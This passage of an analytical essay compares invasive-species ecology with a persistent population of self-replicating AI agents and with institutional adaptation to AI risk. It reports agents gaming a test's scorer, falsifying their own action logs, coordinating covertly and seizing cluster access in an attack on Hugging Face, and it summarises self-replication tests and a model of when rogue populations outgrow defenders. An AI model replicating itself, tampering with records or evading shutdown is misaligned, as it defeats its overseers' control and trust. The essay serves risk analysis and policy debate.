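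The Conversation's *Why dingoes should be considered native to mainland Australia* adds two criteria. The first is that dingoes have evolved since they arrived, and now have differently shaped heads and breed less often than their close relatives in Southeast Asia. The second is that their effects on prey are not devastating like those of cats and foxes. The second criterion is more relevant to recovery, but it again depends on the baseline. *Naiveté is not forever*, a study of native bush rats, attributes rapid extinctions and declines among small and medium-sized mammals to dogs, foxes and cats within about 150 years of their introduction, but nobody was recording what happened in the dingo's first 150 years.

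There is still a good case for protecting dingoes. They may suppress cats and foxes, which would help the smaller native mammals that remain. That case depends on what dingoes do now and what would happen without them, so it holds even if the mainland has not recovered from their arrival.

### Whether to judge species by their origin

The dingo is part of a wider dispute about whether a species' origin should matter. Davis (2011) and 18 other ecologists argued in *Nature* that conservationists should set priorities by whether a species benefits or harms biodiversity, human health, ecological services and economies. They pointed out that a native insect, the mountain pine beetle, was probably killing more trees in North America than any other insect.

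Their most persuasive example of wasted effort was the campaign against tamarisks, shrubs from Eurasia and Africa. Americans spent 70 years trying to suppress tamarisks as "water thieves", and Congress authorized $80 million for the work between 2005 and 2009. Researchers have since found that tamarisks use water at about the same rate as comparable native plants. Tamarisks also survive under water management that kills native trees, and an endangered native bird, the southwestern willow flycatcher, now prefers to nest in them, so removing them could harm it. In terms of the four outcomes, tamarisks have taken over a function of the lost trees, which is a reason to keep them, but the trees have not recovered.

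Most introduced species have a mixture of negative, neutral and positive effects. In *Invasive species denialism*, Boltovskoy, Paolucci and Sylvester argue that nobody should call a well-supported report of a neutral or positive effect misleading merely because it might weaken interest in controlling invasions. If researchers expect to be accused of denialism for reporting that a species' impact has declined, the published record will contain too few declines.

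Simberloff (2011), in *Non-natives*, replied on behalf of 141 scientists that managers already set priorities by impact and do not oppose non-native species as such. The disagreement is over species that seem harmless now. The Brazilian pepper shrub was in Florida for decades before its severe effects appeared, and other species have subtle early effects, for instance on soil, that later alter whole ecosystems. In a separate letter to *Nature*, Lerdau and Wickham added that control is often cheapest soon after detection, but studies of impact can take years.

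A hypothetical calculation shows why this argument is strong for new arrivals. Suppose that removing a plant costs $10,000 when it first appears and $1 million after it has spread, and that 5% of non-native newcomers turn out to be harmful. Waiting for proof of harm then costs an average of $50,000 per species, five times as much as removing every newcomer immediately. Hejda and colleagues cite a 2012 American study, led by Simberloff, in which established non-native plants were 40 times more likely than native plants to cause ecological problems. If newcomers carried only a fortieth of the assumed risk, waiting would cost an average of $1,250 per species, and early removal would waste money.

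A species' origin is a useful rough predictor of its effects when nobody has measured them. The figure of 40 may be too high if people look harder for problems among non-native species, but the true ratio would have to be far lower to reverse the result.

Davis and the other ecologists had conceded that harmless species might become harmful later, but said that the same was true of natives. The Czech survey partly supports them, since dense stands of native and invasive plants reduced the number of other species by similar amounts. However, the survey compared only species that were already dominant, so it can't show how likely a newcomer is to become dominant. The difference between native and non-native species is large for extinctions. Hejda and colleagues cite an analysis of global records in which non-native species contributed to 25% of plant extinctions and 33% of extinctions of land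 and freshwater animals, while native species contributed to fewer than 5% and 3%. Davis and the others did make an exception for invasive predators and diseases on islands and in lakes, where they are a major extinction threat.

The 2026 review by Haubrock and colleagues strengthens the reply to Davis, though it doesn't try to settle the whole dispute. They criticize classifications based on present impact because these overlook "sleeper populations", which do little harm until the climate, land use or some other condition changes. They also report that the impact of 97.9% of Germany's 1,962 established non-native species is unknown, so present effects could guide decisions about only around 41 of them. Many of the others may well do little harm, but the missing data can't show that.

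The same review accepts part of the critics' case, that researchers are more likely to publish and cite harmful effects and tend to assume that non-native species are detrimental. Haubrock and colleagues define denialism as the systematic rejection of evidence and distinguish it from such criticism, so they largely grant what Boltovskoy and colleagues asked for.

Judging an invader by its effects is better than judging it by its origin if researchers have studied it for a long time and compare the site with its state before the invasion, or with a good substitute. For a recent arrival that nobody has studied, origin is a sensible reason for caution. Under either rule, losses can stop without the site having recovered.

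### Which declines are recoveries

In its plainest sense, "recovery" means the return of what the invader reduced. The stiltgrass experiment supports using the word this way for native herbs, but not for trees in the burned areas. Plum Lake's plants also nearly fit this definition. In both places, the invader had become scarce first.

There is much less evidence that native populations recover fully while the invader is still common. The lace monitor may be the best candidate, since it seems to do well alongside cane toads, but this evidence covers only one species and comes from comparing places rather than following one population over time.

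"Partial recovery" is accurate for the total mass of algae in the Belarusian lakes, but nobody has shown that the original species returned. "Adaptation" is more accurate for the black snakes, because researchers measured their traits and not their numbers. The brown trout studies support "a decline in measured impact" but not a recovery, because local extinctions could have produced the same trend. The dingo evidence shows that some native mammals can coexist with dingoes, but the mainland has lost its thylacines and devils.

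## Whether a persistent AI population would follow the same course

Several writers have compared AI systems that spread by themselves with invasive species. If the comparison holds, the harm from such systems might ease with time, as giant hogweed's effect on Czech grassland did, or it might keep growing, like the damage from Argentine ants around San Diego. Studies of invasions can't show which is more likely, but they suggest what to look for.

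A persistent AI population is a group of AI system copies that keep running and replacing themselves and that no responsible party can stop entirely. Its members would probably be agents, which are AI models connected to software that lets them carry out long tasks with little supervision. The definition doesn't depend on size, so a few dozen agents qualify if nobody can switch them off. It also doesn't require the population to cause harm, just as the botanical definition of a naturalized plant doesn't require the plant to cause harm.

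*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how carelessness could start such a population. An organisation believes it has shut down its agents, but some have copied themselves, obtained computing power elsewhere and continue to act without oversight. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) define growth more strictly. Copying a model's files to another computer counts only if the result is an active system that can help add more, though recruiting an agent that is already running also counts.

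As of December 2026, no AI population is publicly known to meet the definition. The evidence so far is about the abilities a population would need to meet it.

### Tests of self-replication

In 2024, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Researchers at first tested the necessary skills separately. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from 2025, covered obtaining resources, copying a model out of its owner's systems, setting it up on new computers and keeping it there for long periods. The five leading models tested were not a credible threat, but they could do many of the component tasks and were improving fast.

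Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working AI model there. The table shows how often the leading commercial models succeeded, excluding runs in which they refused.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
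| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These models installed a smaller, freely available model called Qwen instead of copying themselves, because they had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Qwen succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts, so a population that Opus 4.6 started in this way would consist of models much less capable than Opus 4.6.

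The freely available models copied themselves. One spread across four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the team then stopped the experiment. In a separate series, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If those figures applied to a single chain, three successes in a row without a retry would happen about once in 1,000 attempts, but a real agent could retry. The later targets also had different weaknesses, so the decline doesn't show that the copies were deteriorating.

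None of this shows that copies could survive for long. The servers had no other defences once the agents exploited a single flaw, and the team told the agents where to find the servers. Few servers on the open internet have the powerful processors that these models need, and Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable ones would probably be the main obstacle. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thinks the largest models need too many resources to replicate themselves for now. Other experts in the article say that moving such large model files across a monitored network would look suspicious.

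Broader reviews are also cautious, but they rely on evidence from older models. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed conflicted. They covered systems available up to mid-2025, before almost all of the rise in the table. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect runaway AI, states that agents can't yet replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques, based on a 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute. The laboratory result from May 2026 weakens that statement but doesn't overturn it, since people chose the targets.

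It is also unclear how often an agent would try to replicate. Air and colleagues cite one study in which more than half of the models tested tried to when they were under pressure and had the means. But the UK institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their recorded reasoning suggests that their main aim was to learn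 how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program.

The group of agents was hard to disperse. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been leaving each other messages since May. In early July the security team rebuilt the service that carried the messages, which incidentally wiped the message board. By 8 July the agents had a new one. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters, and later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

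The incident is strong evidence that agents can organise themselves without being asked. It also shows that a group's knowledge can outlast its members, because agents left their findings for others and one named a successor to continue its work. In Crawley and Tanaka's terms, the population grew by recruitment.

It provides much less evidence about lasting survival. The agents came from runs that OpenAI had launched, and activity against Hugging Face dropped once many of those runs ended on 12 July (METR doesn't know why so many ended together). A population that depends on its owner for computing power is more like a plant that gardeners keep reintroducing than one that has established itself. METR's account is also incomplete, because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much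 of the reading.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of rogue deployments inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such deployments are a more immediate danger than an AI population running on strangers' computers, and companies have more ways to shut them down.

### Who has compared AI with invasive species

Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), likens dangerous AI agents to an invasive species. He argues that AI populations would meet the basic conditions for natural selection: their members vary, pass on their traits, and spread at different rates because of those traits. He argues that selection would then shape AI systems in ways that are bad for people. He also notes that extreme pursuit of a goal such as power can make an agent less fit, which leaves some room for milder behaviour to spread.

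In Hyperdimensional's *On the loose*, the policy writer Dean Ball calls the arrival of self-sustaining AI inevitable and compares it to a new species entering an ecosystem, in this case the whole digital world. Ball reports meeting people who intend to release such agents deliberately. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems.

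*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* offers a more hopeful comparison, noting that species can also settle into mutualism, where each benefits the other. But mutualism is a possible end state, and an argument that harm fades would have to explain how a harmful population becomes less harmful as it ages. No such published argument has turned up, so applying the evidence on the fading impact of invasive species to AI is extrapolation.

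### The impact formula for AI

The formula from invasion ecology, range × abundance × per capita effect, carries over fairly naturally.

| Term | Invasive species | AI population |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Area occupied | Computer systems reached |
| Abundance | Individuals per unit of area | Running copies per system |
| Per capita effect | Harm per individual | Harm per running copy |

The first two terms multiplied together give the total number of running copies.

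Range is the hardest of the three to define. A hogweed plant shades only the ground around it, but an agent can damage computers that aren't running a copy of it. In July the agents ran on OpenAI's infrastructure and did their damage at Hugging Face, which serves many other organisations. A count of infected machines could badly understate how far the harm extends, so researchers should count affected systems separately.

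The number of copies depends on computing power, and the hardware that a capable copy needs is getting cheaper. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the Qwen model that succeeded 19% of the time needed hardware that rents for $5–8 an hour. A newer, smaller one succeeded 33% of the time on hardware costing $1–2 an hour. If that trend continues, more machines will be able to host a capable copy, much as a warming climate lets a plant grow in new places.

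Harm per copy may change with population size very differently from an invasive animal's per capita effect. Bradley and colleagues found that the first few invasive predators do most of the damage, so each extra one adds less. When agents share discoveries, each extra agent can add more. METR concluded that the group had reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run. Harm per copy could then fall because the population had shrunk, and rise again when it grew, with no change in the agents or in anyone's defences. As with invaders, a fair test would compare early and late populations of similar size.

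### Counterparts to the ecological mechanisms

#### Adaptation by those affected

People and organisations can adapt much faster than snakes. A software fix from one company can protect millions of computers within days. This is closer to how blackbirds learned to mob an owl by watching others, except that a software fix can reach everyone at once.

Information doesn't always travel well, even within one company. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to the July outage didn't know of the board or didn't grasp its importance. They closed the weakness they knew about, and the agents found another route. Unlike a cane toad, which can't look for a new way to poison snakes that have changed their habits, an AI agent can read about a defence and try something else the same afternoon.

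#### Weakening of the invader

Garlic mustard may have become less toxic because the benefit of making its poison no longer justified the resources required. A similar pressure could act on AI agents. If defenders mostly remove copies that cause obvious damage, less conspicuous copies will make up a growing share of those left. These copies might do less harm, which would be a real decline in impact, or they might hide the same harm better. The number of reported incidents would fall in both cases.

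An AI population could also weaken for a simpler reason, which is that copies of a model don't change unless something changes them. A population that kept running the same model would face better defences every year with the same abilities, like an invader that couldn't evolve while the species around it did. This is probably the strongest reason to expect harm to fade.

The comparison with invasive species fails if the AI population can upgrade itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) reserves its highest level of independence for agents that cover their own costs, rewrite their own code and test the changes. Even agents that can't do all this could replace their old model with a newer one, since developers publish capable models for anyone to download.

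#### Accumulating enemies

For an AI population, the counterparts of pathogens are security teams, police, companies that rent out computing power, and AI systems that hunt for rogue copies. Their effect depends on how fast they remove copies. *Self-Sovereign Agent* states that a population persists when new copies start faster than defenders take old ones down.

Crawley and Tanaka turn the race into an equation. In each round of attempts to spread,

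change in population = N × (κ × p − μ)

A population of AI agents grows only if *p* is greater than *μ* ÷ *κ*, where *p* is the chance that the agents' joint attempt succeeds, *κ* is the number of agents each existing one adds after a success, and *μ* is the share lost in the meantime. Agents that collaborate are more likely to succeed in larger groups, so *p* rises with the number of agents, *N*. There can therefore be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect and have long known of it in animals.

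In the paper's worked example, a population of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time and needs a 20% success rate to grow. The success rate rises only slowly with population size, so the critical size is about 463 agents. The other rows below use the same formula with different invented values.

| Success rate of 16 agents | Success rate needed for growth | Critical population |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 463 |
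| 10% | 25% | About 2,900 |
| 15% | 20% | About 90 |
| 15% | 25% | About 570 |

If defenders remove copies 25% faster, the needed rate rises from 20% to 25% and the critical size rises sixfold. A modest gain in the agents' ability cuts the critical size by four fifths, so the two changes together nearly cancel out. Nobody knows the real values. Crawley and Tanaka say they haven't shown that current populations are near a threshold. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16.

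They also assume that agents are lost at a constant rate. If large populations are easier to detect, the loss rate would rise with numbers, just as soil pathogens build up under a dense stand of hogweed, and growth could stop before the population became very large. That depends on defenders detecting the agents in time. Air and colleagues report that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically took 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report. A shortage of suitable machines might stop the population's growth before defenders did.

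#### Turnover in the community

The systems most vulnerable to AI agents may also disappear. A small firm that suffers repeated break-ins might close its online service, and its customers would move to a larger competitor with better security. Average losses per firm would fall even though no firm had become safer. It would be a mistake to call that a recovery, as Závorka and colleagues warned in the case of brown trout.

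An AI population built on a newer model could also replace one that people have learned to handle, much as quagga mussels replaced zebra mussels and did more damage. The harm from each population might fade while the total harm from AI populations kept rising.

### Competing rates of change

The largest difference from a biological invasion is probably speed. The black snakes and the hogweed changed over decades, whereas Claude Opus went from 6% to 81% on the replication test between models released nine months apart. Air and colleagues cite a METR estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, or eightfold in a year. *Signals in the Noise* uses an older doubling time of seven months, which would still more than triple task length in a year.

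Defences can also change within months, sometimes with help from the same AI models. What matters is which side changes faster, and a simple formula illustrates this:

harm per copy after *t* years = H × e^((g − a)t)

*H* is the harm each copy does per year at the start, *g* is the yearly growth rate of harmful capability, and *a* is the rate at which people and institutions adjust. The values below are invented and are not forecasts.

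| g | a | Change in harm per copy each year | Harm per copy after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | +22% | 2.7 × H |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −18% | 0.37 × H |
| 0 | 0.3 | −26% | 0.22 × H |

In the last row, the population never upgrades its model, and its harm falls even though people adjust no faster than in the first row. At the other extreme, if harmful capability grew as fast as METR's task lengths, *g* would be about 2.1, and adjustment would have to remove seven eighths of the harm per copy every year just to keep it level. This calculation is a reason to measure *g*, not an estimate of it, because longer tasks don't translate directly into more harm.

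Total harm can rise even as harm per copy falls. If each copy does 18% less damage every year but the number of copies grows by 35% a year, total annual damage rises by about 10% a year. Even if the number of copies stays constant, cumulative damage keeps growing. With the values in the second row, it would eventually reach five times the first year's rate, with almost two thirds of it occurring in the first five years.

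The formula treats all harm as gradual and repairable. It would count a single attack that killed many people or permanently destroyed something as a brief spike, even though later adjustment wouldn't undo the harm. The formula also treats *g* and *a* as constant and independent, but adjustment may speed up after a shocking incident and slow down during a quiet period, and agents may get better at evading defences in response to them.

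The formula also leaves out deliberate strategy. Fire ants don't avoid traps to look scarce, but a capable AI population might do little harm while it was weak or under observation and much more later. Its early record would then look like successful adjustment. There is no evidence that the agents in July had such a plan. But they did work on falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The alterations it saw were small tests, and the reasoning behind them concerned the automated scorer rather than people. Anyone measuring whether an AI population's harm was fading would still need evidence that the population couldn't tamper with.

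## Whether institutions would adjust, and the risk of complacency

Even if the AI systems in a persistent population never became milder, the people and organisations around them might learn to cope. That hope rests on four premises:

1. A new capability does the most harm while defences are unprepared for it.
2. Institutions learn from that harm, or from warnings of it.
3. The capability they face does not improve faster than they do.
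4. No early loss is irreversible.

If all four premises are true, harm declines even though the AI systems remain. If the premise about irreversible losses is false, the yearly rate of harm could still fall, but some of the accumulated loss would be permanent. A bad enough early loss could also destroy the institutions that were supposed to learn.

### How adjustment is supposed to work

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as changing society to reduce the expected harm from AI, taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. The paper compares this to adapting to climate change rather than cutting emissions. In its account, someone uses a capability, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Society can intervene at each step. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence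 makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

The running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails tailored to particular people. A company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep false documents among the real ones, so that a thief doesn't know which to trust. For attacks on infrastructure, remedies include backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the electricity grid.

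Several modest measures can together greatly reduce harm because each acts on what remains after the previous one. If avoidance, defence and remedy each remove 30% of the remaining harm, about 34% of the original harm is left (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). This holds only if the measures fail independently, which they may not do against an agent that can study all three.

Bernardi and colleagues point to pedestrian collisions and smoking in the United Kingdom, which both rose and later fell. Neither fell without intervention. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths, and measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood.

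Adjustment on that timescale would be far too slow for AI, so defenders need a head start. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that they could get one from the interval before a dangerous capability becomes widely available, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". The best models keep getting more expensive to train, but once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it drops quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. During the buffer, defenders already know what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers can lengthen it by delaying the release of openly available versions, and researchers can do so by forecasting the capability earlier.

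Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give another reason to expect some time to adjust. They think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in AI itself will. But they also think existing institutions need serious reform, and that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

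### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, deliberately created a buffer. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic kept it from the public and on 7 April launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access so they could secure important software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, explains that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations on 2 June.

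Finding flaws was easier than fixing them. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, and Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The May figures in the table come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from a later update to the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

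| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, while the backlog tripled. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

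The backlog isn't a direct measure of danger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, and some will be wrong. The security company VulnCheck says in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor, and not yet decided on the other nine. The real flaws existed before anyone reported them, so every patch is a gain. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic has confirmed further flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

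VulnCheck counts only 217 repairs, compared with the other figure of 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to what each side counted. VulnCheck used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the higher figure includes every fix maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report.

Both figures leave out most of the programme. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July, compared with 5,500 from its open-source scanning between April and October. As Cornelißen notes, outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own software. These partners may well be doing better than the volunteers. Businesses using an Anthropic tool with a weaker public model patched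 more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code.

The head start over other developers was short. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed it. The OpenAI model was generally available by 13 May (Schneier, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*), about five weeks after Glasswing began. Software companies customarily allow 90 days between a flaw's discovery and its publication, so a comparable model reached the public before the normal repair period had ended for even the first flaws discovered.

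"Comparable" needs some qualification, because ten attempts are too few to distinguish a model that succeeds 20% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time. In later tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5, and also solved a harder simulation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the simulated network had no active defences. A company that runs a public model can also block dangerous requests, which nobody can do reliably once a model's files are free to download.

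By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them. VulnCheck argues that the danger was overstated. But early repairs may have worked, attackers may have had easier ways in, or some attacks may have gone unnoticed. Nobody can rerun the year without the restricted release, so the low number doesn't show how much harm Glasswing prevented.

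### How well the premises hold

#### Early harm and unprepared defences

Cars and cigarettes don't fit well with the idea that harm is greatest at the start. Both did little damage when few people used them and did the most damage much later. Attackers also need time to learn what a new tool can do.

A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that the premise is about harm per use, which can fall while use is still growing. But harm per use can also rise if more comes to depend on the systems under attack. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. An attack that only inconveniences a water company today could shut it down once the company relies on AI to run its pumps.

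#### Whether institutions learn

Glasswing is good evidence that well-staffed organisations can learn within weeks, but it is less encouraging for software that depends on a few volunteers. Bernardi and colleagues list three things that can stop a society from acting even when some of its members understand the risk: too little shared awareness, too little institutional capacity, and poor coordination between countries.

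An institution can also learn the wrong lesson. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, accepts that some government review of new AI models will probably be necessary, but doubts that an arbitrary process with unknown standards and contested legal authority would reliably make anyone safer. It adds that rules about public release would not cover models that companies run internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were running in one of OpenAI's own tests.

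The reply is that institutions can replace a bad first rule with a better one. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, measures whether it worked, and starts again, but the correction depends on someone paying for the measurement.

#### Whether capability outruns them

A five-week lead gives a water company little time to overhaul its computers. Toner concedes that buffers may prove too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

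Kapoor and colleagues could answer that a capability has little effect until organisations change how they work. In hacking, that delay probably helps attackers more than defenders. Kapoor and colleagues see AI advancing fastest on tasks where success is easy to verify, and an attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked. The defender has to get thousands of organisations to install an update, which is the kind of slow human change that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

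Toner's buffers apply to a fixed level of capability, so they help most against an AI population that never upgrades its model. Toner also excludes AI takeover from her argument. She writes that people have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than themselves.

#### Losses that can't be undone

The premise that every early loss can be reversed is false as a general claim. A successful attack on a hospital can kill people, and nobody can recall a stolen weapon design. Bernardi and colleagues add that some harms prevent a return to the earlier state. If AI displaced many workers at once, for example, the resulting unrest could be harder to deal with than the early job losses would have been.

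The argument works only if it is limited to harms that can be reversed. Banks can refund stolen money and firms can restore deleted files from backups, so learning from early losses is a tolerable strategy in those cases. Remedies come too late for deaths and other permanent losses, so avoidance and defence have to be in place before the first serious attack.

### When adjustment means depending less on people

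The four premises also assume, without stating it, that institutions will adjust in ways that keep serving people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) doubts this. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have looked after human interests partly because they could not run without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI systems take over those roles, institutions need people less and have weaker reasons to respond to them. This can happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. A company that keeps people in every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and the firms that gain can use their wealth to influence the state.

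A hypothetical bank loses money to AI agents that deceive its clerks. It replaces the clerks with an AI system that approves or refuses every payment, and fraud falls by 90%. The bank has adjusted very well by the usual measures, but a customer whose payment the system wrongly refuses can no longer find anyone with the authority to overrule it. If the bank records only fraud, its figures will leave out these refusals and the problem will look solved.

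The same can happen to oversight. Bernardi and colleagues describe how AI systems may produce work and records that people struggle to check, which leads institutions to rely on AI auditors. Reported failures could then fall because nobody outside the AI systems can recognise them. A decade with few reported failures could mean that defences had improved, or that people had lost the influence they would need to object.

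This argument is mostly theoretical, and there is a good counterargument. Many countries protect the pensions of retired people, who no longer work, because retirees vote and younger people expect to retire. Legal rights can therefore outlast economic usefulness. People might also use their own AI systems to monitor governments and companies. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on human workers and soldiers, and that nobody knows how well rights would hold up in a society that didn't. The disagreement is about whether votes and laws would still constrain institutions that no longer needed people.

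### Predicting a decline and doing less

People who believe that harm will fade may be tempted to spend less on preventing it. Závorka and colleagues worried about this when they found that the harm from brown trout declines. Toner ends her essay by saying that she has failed if readers come away relaxed, and she writes that making use of a buffer takes several large and urgent projects.

Predicting a decline in harm doesn't justify doing less to prevent it if the prediction assumes that the work will be done. Snakes adapt to toads without anyone funding it, though many die in the process, but software gets repaired only if someone pays people to review reports and install patches. In the invented figures below, AI-related harm grows by 20% a year if nobody acts and falls by 30% a year under a defence programme. One government keeps the programme, while the other sees the improvement in year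 2, decides that the problem is fading, and cancels it.

| Year | Harm if the programme continues | Harm if it stops after year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 49 | 84 |
| 4 | 34 | 101 |
| 5 | 24 | 121 |
| Total | 277 | 476 |

Both governments had the same encouraging evidence at the end of year 2. The one that stopped because of it suffers about 70% more harm over five years, and its harm is still growing.

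If anything, the hopeful argument is a reason to spend more at the start. Anyone who thinks a capability does most of its damage before defences are ready should want to prepare them as early as possible.

A forecast of declining harm can sometimes justify doing less. If harm would fall just as quickly without a particular programme, the money is better spent elsewhere. Showing this requires comparing similar places with and without the programme.

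### Treating every early harm as permanent

The opposite mistake is to assume that whatever an AI system can damage today will always be vulnerable, so only permanent restrictions will help. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* uses nuclear weapons to show how demanding such restrictions can be. Limiting the spread of these weapons has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. This effort worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make.

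AI has no equally lasting bottleneck. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 model cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. To keep a fixed level of capability scarce, a government would therefore have to watch more and more people, and Toner thinks the effort would become more invasive and less effective.

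Restrictions can also hinder defenders. The Hacker News reports that, in one set of 50 cyberattack tasks, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users of Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for vetted users with permission for defensive work. Only users whom Anthropic had approved to test systems by attacking them could attempt all 50, and the model completed 34. Graduated access takes more work than a ban, but it lets some defenders use the capability they have to prepare for.

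Unnecessary restrictions waste money and limit freedom, but governments can lift them later, even if they are often slow to do so. Excessive confidence that an invasive species' impact will decline also costs money when the harm is repairable, but that loss can be recovered. When the harm might be permanent, excessive confidence is a much worse mistake than unnecessary restriction, and an expensive restriction is easier to defend even if it only delays the harm.

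### Telling a real decline from silence

Reported incidents are a poor guide to whether harm is falling. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI often contributes to harm indirectly and diffusely, much more so than cigarettes do, so victims may not know that AI was involved. Companies may also hide attacks to protect their reputations, and people can stop recording a kind of fraud or outage once it seems normal.

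Suppose AI agents cause 1,000 incidents in one year and victims report half of them. The next year there are 900 incidents, but victims report only 30%. Reports fall from 500 to 270, a drop of 46%, although harm has fallen by only 10%. Investigators could detect the fall in the reporting rate by auditing a random sample of organisations and comparing the incidents they find with those the organisations had reported.

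| Observation | Real decline | Under-reporting | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of staged attacks by hired testers | Falls | No change | No change |
| Damage found in random audits | Falls | No change | No change |
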